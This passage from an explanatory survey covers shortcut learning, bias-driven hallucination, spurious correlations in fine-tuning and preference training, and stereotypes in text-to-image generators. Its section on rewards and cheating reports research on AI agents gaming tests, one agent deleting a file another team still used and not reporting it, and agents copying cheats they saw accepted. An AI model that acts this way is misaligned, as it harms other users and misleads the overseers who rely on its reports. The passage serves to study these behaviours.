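where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\theta$ is the size of the weights at the start. Both kinds of weight can grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push. With 10,000 inputs, $\sqrt{d}$ is 100. The network soon gives $x_3$ as its answer almost every time.

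For the rest of training, the network's error on the bias-aligned examples is small because it is confident and correct on them. These examples therefore change the weights very little, and the bias-conflicting examples are too rare to make up for it. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as the network's confidence rises. Their analysis ends at about the point where the same network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. By then, for large $d$, its accuracy is close to 100% on bias-aligned examples and close to 0% on bias-conflicting ones. The latter is worse than the 50% expected from guessing because $x_3$ points to the wrong answer in every bias-conflicting example.

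The proof requires exceptions to be extremely rare, with $\lambda$ shrinking toward zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the shortcut weights grew too large and then shrank, and several neurons picked up XOR after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network ended up with separate parts for the two rules. In the simplified calculation, which follows a single neuron, the XOR weight grows at the rate

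$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the weakened push from the earlier example. The model learns the intended rule at a rate of 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, which is more than four times slower.

Unlike this network, a large language model has dozens of layers, and its data contains many overlapping cues of varying reliability instead of one exact rule and one shortcut. In this network, one rule is clearly easier because it needs a single input, while the other needs a product of two. There is no agreed measure of how easy a feature of language is. The theorem shows that standard training can produce the effect without any flaw in the labels, but it can't be used to predict which shortcuts a language model will learn.

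Language models also train on far more data, which helps only under certain conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. The learner favors the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that record whatever it fails to predict. A shortcut that fails 5% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits to record per example. If the intended rule never fails but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total than the shortcut after about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut never fails in the training data, more data of the same kind will not make the learner switch. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic test moved from feature to feature in the order this account predicts. The account also predicts that more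 data can do harm by leading the learner to adopt a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere.

### Pretraining and confident false statements

Many associations in pretraining text link names to facts. Surnames ending in "-kov", for example, often appear with Russian birthplaces. A model may then state confidently that someone with such a surname was born in Russia, even if its training text never mentioned that person. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies how such associations lead to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

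Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A setting called $\rho$ controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. They described 10,000 of these people in 50 differently worded texts each and pretrained small language models on the texts. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of those people, and kept everyone else for testing.

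When surnames carried no information, some standard methods could distinguish made-up answers from remembered ones, either by measuring the model's confidence or by training a simple classifier on its internal activity. When $\rho$ was 0.9, most of these methods failed. The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, on the invented people.

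If surnames determine birth cities 90% of the time, a model that guesses a stranger's birth city from their surname will be right at least 90% of the time, so its confidence is reasonable in that sense. But the model states the guess as if it were a known fact about that person, and its confidence doesn't distinguish guesses from known facts. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. Even a model that has memorized its training data will be confident about unseen cases wherever the correlation is strong, provided it also generalizes well. A model that only memorizes would avoid the problem, but it would be useless for new cases.

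Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. As $\rho$ rose, the models did this less often and recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data. The loss of recall fits the mechanism in the XOR case. Once a model can get most of the answers from surnames, little error remains for it to learn the facts about each individual.

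Increasing model size did not reduce the problem in these experiments, and Wang and colleagues call it "immune to model scaling". But the models had only 100 million to 1 billion weights, so the experiments don't establish this for the much larger models in use today.

The researchers did find a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. They measured how closely a question and the model's answer are associated by comparing two sets of Wikipedia articles, those that mention the things in the question ($A_q$) and those that mention the things in the answer ($A_a$):

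$$J = \frac{|A_q \cap A_a|}{|A_q \cup A_a|}$$

When the overlap was high, the models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently across ten attempts. In tests of two open models, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the answers with the highest overlap. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment, because a high overlap can also reflect a true association, and Wang and colleagues could not vary the overlap alone.

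### A planted token in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a formatting artifact, such as the leftover HTML often found in web text, can easily correlate with a label by chance. Mateos Salles (2026) simulated such accidents in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honors thesis at Brown University, by inserting dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class.

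The thesis mostly examines LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that corrects them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the corrected version is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192, and a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000. A higher rank lets the adapter change the model in more independent ways.

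In the most extreme test, every training text in one class contained a single planted date. Mateos Salles then added a date to all 25,000 test texts in both classes. The model assigned 98.7% of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When the dates had been in the other class, it assigned 98.0% to that class. A model fine-tuned on clean texts split them 56% to 44%. As with the joined pictures, the shortcut never failed in training, so training did not discourage the model from using it.

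Other tests planted tokens in only half of the texts in one class, so the model had to learn something else to classify the rest. The table below gives results for a model with 335 million weights that classified movie reviews. Each figure is the model's accuracy on test reviews with planted tokens minus its accuracy on clean ones, in percentage points. A larger gap means the model relied more on the tokens.

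| Planted in each affected review | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of the review's length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of the review's length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of the review's length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

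Mateos Salles concludes that a larger adapter strengthens the shortcut when there are few planted tokens and weakens it when there are many. The proposed explanation is that even a rank-1 adapter has room for a simple cue like a planted token, while the content of a review needs more room. Extra capacity would then strengthen the shortcut when one token is enough to remove most of the error, and go to learning the content when errors remain despite heavy planting.

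The results only partly support this. Single dates did not follow the pattern in this model, and heavy planting did not always follow it either. For example, on a set of common-sense questions, the gap for a 3-billion-parameter model grew from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.8 at rank 64.

Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. With heavy planting in movie reviews, the gap for Llama-3-8B was below one point at every rank, but a Mistral model with 24 billion weights had a gap of 12.3 points. Longer training reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. For the smallest model with a rank-1 adapter, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. This is consistent with the XOR simulations, in which the network learned the intended rule late and kept the shortcut.

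The training objective can matter more than the size of the adapter. Mateos Salles also fine-tuned CLIP after adding a patch to every training image of one class. Fine-tuning only the image encoder as a classifier produced a gap of about 10 points, while fine-tuning the whole model to match images with captions usually produced a gap of less than 0.1. The captions never mentioned the patch, which may have kept the model from relying on it.

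### Preference training

Language models go through several kinds of post-training with different objectives. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses individual answers marked as good or bad. A preferred answer may differ from a rejected one in ways unrelated to quality, such as length, and preference training sometimes teaches a model little more than to write longer answers.

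*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on training data with planted patterns. In one dataset, the good answers to questions about a passage contained a date and the bad answers did not. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, with the 10% result first and the 90% second.

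| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, good solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math, right answers always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Passage questions, good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passage questions, answer never in the first 30% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
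| Passage questions, good answer always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in math and supervised fine-tuning is stronger on questions about a passage. That conclusion compares the methods' scores, but the effect of the planted pattern is the change in score from 10% to 90%. By that measure, DPO was the most stable method on passage questions as well, and supervised fine-tuning had the two largest drops. Planted words and dates made almost no difference to any method. The most damaging patterns restricted what a good answer could be or where the model could find it.

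DPO's stability may partly reflect gentler training. Supervised fine-tuning went through the data three times, with a learning rate four to seven times higher than the preference methods used in their single pass, so it may have changed the models more, for better or worse. The comparison doesn't include scores from before the training, which would help settle this. Nearly every model also scored close to zero on two instruction-following tasks, so those tasks provide little evidence about shortcuts.

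### Rewards and cheating

In reward-based training, the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For example, the check might run the model's program against a set of tests. A program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem gets the same reward as a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking.

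The security startup Gray Swan measures such cheating in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which puts 20 models through 25 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task to complete. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case. An agent with instructions to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the rates:

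| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. The rates measure how often finished models cheat, so they do not identify which stage of training taught the models to do it. An Anthropic study that Faisal mentions provides more direct evidence. In that study, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

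Cheating resembles a shortcut because passing the check usually goes with doing the task properly, and training cannot distinguish the two when they coincide. But the labels in Waterbirds are correct, so misclassifying a gull in a forest still counts as an error and pushes the classifier toward the right rule. A successful cheat earns full reward, so more examples with the same check would only strengthen it. An agent can also create its own opportunities to cheat, for instance by tampering with the scoring program, while a classifier can only use the cues in the picture it is given.

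Another difference is that a cheating model may be able to recognize that it has broken a rule. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described the action as wrong less than half the time. Some described it as permitted, possibly because they had misinterpreted the task. As with any shortcut, whether an action counts as cheating depends on what the task designer intended.

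Cheating also depends strongly on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models working as teams of agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Those instructions nearly make passing the tests the goal, so some of these agents may have thought they were doing the task as asked. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The models' weights did not change during these experiments, so the agents picked up the behavior from the text they were given, much as smaller models pick up a misleading trigger from the examples in a prompt.

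## Which stereotypes do text-to-image models reproduce?

Text-to-image models reproduce stereotypes about gender, race, wealth and nationality. They also tend to show men at work and women posing, even when both have the same job. Researchers usually measure these patterns by generating many images from one prompt, labeling the people in them and comparing the totals with a reference distribution. The labels are often not reliable enough to justify the precise percentages that studies report. Models also differ in whom they draw by default. For the prompt "a human being", one leading product draws almost only men and another draws mostly women.

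### Traits, occupations and objects

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this research in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 short prompts that named a trait, an occupation or a household object, and generated 100 images from each prompt.

The trait prompts had the form "a photo of the face of an attractive person". The model depicted attractive people with features such as pale skin, blue eyes and long, straight hair, poor people and thugs with dark skin, and terrorists with brown skin and dark beards. Its happy couples all appeared to be a man and a woman. Bianchi and colleagues describe these images rather than measure them, but the patterns are striking because none of the prompts mentioned race or sexual orientation.

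One study compared generated images of people in ten occupations with US workforce figures. The researchers used CLIP, which converts a picture into a list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over photographs of real people in each self-reported race and gender group, then gave each generated image the label of the closest average. By this method, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women.

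For cooks and chefs, the skew reversed the pattern in the workforce figures rather than exaggerating it. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model associates whiteness with prestige.

CLIP can mislabel images. It encodes the whole picture, so clothing or background could affect the label. It also learned from web data, so it may have picked up the same associations being tested. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole 43-point gap for software developers, but they make the smaller differences uncertain.

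When a prompt named an object but no region, the images tended to look North American. Bianchi and colleagues compared images of "a front door" with images of front doors in North America, Asia and Africa. Measured by CLIP, 99% of the doors generated without a region were most similar to the North American ones, and the results for kitchens, armchairs and backyards were similar. The comparison didn't include Europe, so the default may be Western rather than specifically North American. When the prompt mentioned Africa, the objects often looked poor or worn.

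### Requests that contradict the stereotype

Text-to-image models can reproduce a stereotype even when the prompt contradicts it. For "a white poor person", Stable Diffusion still gave most of the people dark skin, sometimes combined with blue eyes. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple or broken-down building. Describing the man as wealthy put him in a suit but left the house much the same. Google Image Search returned a picture of an African man in front of an ornate house, so a lack of suitable photographs on the web does not fully explain this result.

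OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had similar problems. For the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else. When Bianchi and colleagues replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the woman led the meeting.

From such cases they conclude that Stable Diffusion is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness. This claim is stronger than their evidence, which consists of selected examples without success rates. When Dai and colleagues tested the newer Qwen-Image, about half of such requests succeeded even where the default was strongest, so a default usually makes the opposite image harder to get but not impossible.

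A model can follow prompts well and still default to stereotypes. Dai and colleagues also gave their neutral prompts to three other generators and had an AI model score how strongly each image showed the relevant stereotype, from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had both the highest share of images that matched the prompt, at 99.6%, and the highest stereotype score, at 3.49. All four generators averaged above 3, and all four drew a white couple when asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony. Scores for ordinary prompts would probably be lower because of how Dai and colleagues selected the scenes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or occupation, which makes its score harder to compare.

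### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether newer models have weaker defaults. They used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 images, covering 20 occupations with five neutral phrasings of each prompt. They then labeled the images with DeepFace, a program that guesses gender, race and age from faces. Overall, 76.4% of the images showed men.

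In US workforce data, women average about 50% of workers across these 20 occupations, so a model that copied the workforce would draw roughly as many women as men. The table gives each version's share of men, its average distance from an even split, and how far its share of women falls short of the workforce figures. The last column covers only the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female.

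| Model | Men | Distance from even split | Shortfall of women, all occupations | Shortfall of women, historically female occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

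The skew rose up to SDXL and then fell. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium comes nearly seven points closer to the workforce than version 1.5 but no closer to an even split, so whether it is fairer depends on the reference distribution. This is because most of the additional women appear in jobs that women already dominate. Between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2% in the historically female occupations, but only from about 96.5% to 95% in the other ten. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pilots were 98% male, a higher share than in any earlier version.

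Many of these errors differ from the usual occupational stereotypes. The first three versions drew men in 76% to 83% of their images of teachers and 71% to 80% of their images of social workers, although women hold most of these jobs and people commonly associate both with women. The older versions seem to draw a man unless an occupation is very strongly associated with women, and sometimes even then.

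Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They measured sensitivity as the spread in the share of men across the five phrasings, and this spread averaged 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium. But they generated only 20 images per occupation for each phrasing. If a model drew men and women equally often regardless of wording, chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points. So the measure would tend to rise as an occupation moved closer to an even split, even if wording had no effect.

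### How much the settings and labels matter

The comparison between versions is weakened by image size, because Gupta and Brown generated every Stable Diffusion image at 512 by 512 pixels. That is the normal size for the two older versions, but SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are designed for about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and can produce distorted or badly framed pictures at smaller sizes. This could partly explain SDXL's high share of men. But the low resolution can't have had a large effect in the same direction on every model, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was also run below its intended size and had the lowest share of men.

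DeepFace is another source of error. One of the researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the program on 48. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. Gupta and Brown also ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even if it finds no face, which could add errors for images of a firefighter or a construction worker on the job. Even so, to produce a 76% share of men from a balanced set of images, DeepFace would have to mislabel women as men often, and much more often than the reverse.

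Results for individual occupations can depend heavily on the method. Bianchi and colleagues found that all of Stable Diffusion 1.4's nurses were women, while Gupta and Brown classified 35% of version 1.5's nurses as men. The two versions are similar, so much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and the labeling. Bianchi and colleagues asked for a photo of a face and labeled it with CLIP. Gupta and Brown used several phrasings, including workplace scenes, and labeled the results with DeepFace.

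Some of the workforce figures combine jobs with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown's figure for cleaners, 46% women, is an average of two US job categories in which women hold about 29% and 89% of the jobs. Their figure for scientists, 48%, combines physics, with about 20% women, and psychology, with about 75%. Using a different category would change the size of the gaps between the images and the workforce, but women made up only 8% to 20% of the cleaners the models drew, which is below their share in either cleaning category.

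### German workforce figures and human votes

Comparing generated images with another country's workforce can give a different result. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) generated 21,140 images with five models, using English and German prompts for 151 occupations. They compared the shares of men and women with German employment statistics and found no general increase in bias relative to the workforce. The main exception was Playground v2.5, which showed a higher share of men in technical jobs than in the employment statistics.

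This does not directly contradict the US results, because Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors of the economy rather than single occupations. An excess of men in one job could cancel out an excess of women in another. German job titles also complicate the comparison. An ordinary German prompt for an accountant uses the grammatically masculine "Buchhalter", but another set of prompts uses feminine titles such as "Buchhalterin". If both sets count toward the totals, they would bring the shares of men and women closer together, whichever gender the model shows by default.

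The models differed in the gender and race of the people they generated. DALL-E 3 generated about as many women as men, FLUX.1-dev generated more women, and the other three generated more men. The table shows how often FairFace, another automatic classifier, labeled the people as white. Its last column comes from a website where volunteers saw up to four images from each of two models and voted on which set was less biased. Klassert and colleagues turned the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

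| Model | White, English prompts | White, German prompts | Human rating on bias (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% | 1114 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% | 1024 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% | 1010 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% | 952 |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% | 900 |

Switching the prompt from English to German raised the share of white people in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images by 29 percentage points. The people a model depicts by default can therefore depend heavily on the language of the prompt.

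The human ratings broadly agree with the measurements. On the usual scale, the gap between DALL-E 3 and Playground v2.5 means that voters would prefer DALL-E 3 about 77% of the time. FLUX.1-dev favors women but still received a low rating, so Klassert and colleagues suggest that voters do not care which gender a model favors. Race may explain the low rating better, since the overall ranking closely follows the share of white people in the English images.

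The votes are weak evidence, however. The 1,377 votes cover three questions, so only 459 of them concern bias. Four images are also too few to show much about a model's tendencies, since a model that draws men and women equally often would still draw four people of the same gender one time in eight.

### Men working and women posing

A model can stereotype a person even when the user has chosen that person's gender, and counting the men and women in its images cannot detect this. To study such stereotypes, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, generated pairs of images from prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so any systematic difference between them had to come from that word.

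They then had an AI model describe each person's activity, gaze, posture, clothing and surroundings, telling it to write "the person" and not to guess gender. From these descriptions they compiled a fixed list of features before comparing men with women. They scored each image by how closely it matched the way the same generator shows women in other occupations. Features that mark gender itself, such as facial hair, did not count as bias.

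All four generators showed the requested gender in at least 97% of images, so counting the men and women would reveal almost no problem. But the average difference between the woman's score and the man's ranged from 0.42 standard deviations in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.83 in PixArt-Σ. In a typical pair, the man examines a dog or works at a machine while the woman smiles at the camera.

The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was larger in occupations where few women work. This suggests the models do not just draw women one way and men another. Women also looked younger relative to men in better-paid occupations.

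This design doesn't need a gender classifier because the prompt states the gender. But it relies on an AI model to describe the images, and that model could describe the same pose differently for a man and a woman, even when told to ignore gender. Chakraborty and colleagues partly guard against this by using separate programs to locate objects and measure body position.

### Who looks attractive

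Models also tend to generate faces that people rate as more attractive than real ones, even when the prompt doesn't mention looks. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems with such prompts, which combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels, two genders and eight occupations. In the study, 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of faces on a scale from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 systems with enough ratings averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

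The models gave some groups more of this advantage than others. Alvero and colleagues scored all the faces with three automatic measures of attractiveness. The highest-ranked group differed between measures, but faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people took the bottom three places on all of them.

The measures could be biased toward white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs. On one measure, white people scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black people in photographs and 0.61 above them in generated images. On another, the gap grew from 0.38 to 0.74. A constant bias toward white faces would produce the same gap in both, so the generators appear to widen it. But this check cannot rule out that the same smooth skin or flattering light raises scores more for white faces than for Black faces.

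The automatic measures agree only moderately with human judgments and sometimes contradict them. Midjourney's faces came closer to ordinary photographs between versions 6 and 8 by the automatic measures, but the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. An apparent improvement may therefore reflect a change in style that the automatic measures handle poorly.

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether such images affect how people judge others. In a simulated hiring task, 570 US adults rated job candidates with fixed written qualifications. Two groups rated the same 12 candidates with real faces, along with eight others whose faces were AI-generated for one group and real for the comparison group. The AI group advanced the 12 shared candidates to an interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% in the comparison group, and rated them slightly less trustworthy. The researchers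 had picked the generated faces for high attractiveness, so typical output might have a smaller effect. The generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish and racial mix, so attractiveness may not be the cause.

### Labels for people who do not exist

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stable Bias* that people in generated images are fictional, so they have no gender or ethnicity for even a perfect classifier to identify. A classifier can only label how they look, based on the labeled photographs it was trained on. The paper instead compares sets of generated images directly. For example, researchers can check whether a model's pictures of a profession resemble its pictures for prompts that name a particular gender or ethnicity. Using this method, Luccioni and colleagues found that the outputs correlated with US workforce demographics but consistently under-represented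 marginalized groups.

Researchers can also have people label the images, as Naik and Nushi did in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. This can catch a classifier's mistakes, but people also judge by appearance. DeepFace and the other classifiers in these studies use only two gender labels, so they can't measure how often a model draws someone who looks androgynous or whether it stereotypes nonbinary people.

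Some stereotypes are barely visible in images. Dai and colleagues found that neither the image generator nor the AI judge could reliably handle contrasts in sexual orientation, disability, nationality or socioeconomic status. When they asked which side of the contrast a neutral image showed, the judge answered "neither" more than 70% of the time. A low score on such a stereotype may just mean that it is hard to see. There are many results on gender and race partly because these are the easiest to label.

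### Opposite defaults in two leading products

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested prompts that didn't mention an occupation, because occupations bring their own associations. In January 2026, Balestri gave four short descriptions of a person to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, both of which now have successors. Each model generated 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in total. DeepFace classified 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men.

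| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

These differences are far too large for ordinary classification errors to explain, since the same program labeled both sets of images. However, GPT drew almost no women for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone", so its overall average depends on which prompts Balestri chose.

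The two models' results were much more similar on race. DeepFace labeled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white, and it labeled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. A separate measurement suggests that the label "white" covers some variety in skin color. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of Gemini's images fell in the third-lightest or a darker category of a six-step scale, compared with about 6% of GPT's. Makeup and warm lighting may account for part of that difference.

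Google's and OpenAI's products have opposite gender defaults even though both were trained largely on web images, so training on the web does not always produce a male default. Differences in training data could still explain the opposite defaults, because neither company publishes its data. The companies may have selected different images from the web, captioned them differently or added other sources.

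Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to what is on the web. This is a guess, since Balestri could not examine how either system works, and the results only partly fit it. An effort to make Gemini's images more diverse would probably have affected race too, yet the people it drew were almost all white. A model that copied a male skew from the web would also be unlikely to draw mostly women for "someone".

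There is better evidence that developers' choices can change the outcome. OpenAI filtered and rebalanced DALL-E 2's training data, and Bianchi and colleagues found that its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both genders, though many other stereotypes remained. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites users' prompts before generating an image, which may help explain why it had the most balanced results in the study by Klassert and colleagues. But a company may change the data, the training and the handling of prompts all at once, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing finished products and need a model whose training images they can inspect.

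## Do diffusion models copy the bias in their data or amplify it?

Researchers have found that Stable Diffusion mostly copies the skew in its training data, although papers on image generators often state that the models exaggerate it. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Stable Diffusion seems to amplify the skew much more than it does because the short prompts in bias tests differ from the captions it learned from. Sampling can add some real amplification.

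### Measuring amplification

Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification by comparing two distances from an even split. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images of an occupation and $T$ is the percentage in the training images, then

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

For engineers, $T$ is 25 and $G$ is 10, so $A$ is $40 - 25 = 15$ points. These figures come from the paper's opening illustration. Its detailed results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are more extreme. Of the training images, 20.6% show women, compared with 0% to 2.6% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt, so $A$ is 18 to 21 points.

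For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues sampled 500 training images whose captions mention the occupation and generated 500 images from each of four prompts. They used CLIP to label the gender of the people in the images, and kept only images with a single face and a confident label. On a sample of 200 images, CLIP's labels matched the majority label from seven human raters 98% of the time.

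The formula does not account for the direction of the skew. Women make up 30.2% of the surgeons in the training images but 82.5% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates for "A photo of the face of a surgeon". The formula gives 12.7 points of amplification, although the model has reversed the skew. With this prompt, the skew reverses for 14 of the 62 occupations, including supervisors, who go from 65.2% women to 18.3%, and nobody has explained why. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations that reverse, so the averages below describe only those that keep their direction.

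### Why captions mention gender

People who write captions tend to mention what is unusual. Captions in the training data indicate gender, through a word like "woman", a pronoun or a first name, for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The images whose captions leave gender out, as neutral prompts do, are therefore more skewed than the training images as a whole.

Women make up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, or 176 in every 1,000. By a rough calculation, dropping the captions that state gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, so the share of women falls to 9%. A model that had learned the data perfectly would therefore draw about 9% women for a neutral prompt, and comparing it with the full 17.6% would wrongly count the difference as amplification. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws 1.6% women for the face prompt, so its amplification is 16 points measured against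 17.6% and about 7 points measured against 9%.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways. Captions with the word "president" are often about the head of a company or a local association, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produces images of national leaders. To reduce such differences, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are, to pick the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The table shows average amplification in points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

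| Captions used for comparison | "A photo of the face of a…" | "A portrait photo of a…" | "A photo of a… smiling" | "A photo of a… at work" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Only those that do not state gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| The 500 closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
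| Closest, and do not state gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

Matching the captions removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. What remains is small enough to be due to chance for the face and smiling prompts, but not for the other two.

Seshadri and colleagues selected captions by their text, without looking at the images, so they did not choose a subset for how well its images matched the model's output. They used Sentence-BERT for this step instead of CLIP because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. They acknowledge that Sentence-BERT may have biases of its own. If it places "nurse" closer to captions that hint at a woman, the matched images will be more skewed and the measured amplification will be too low.

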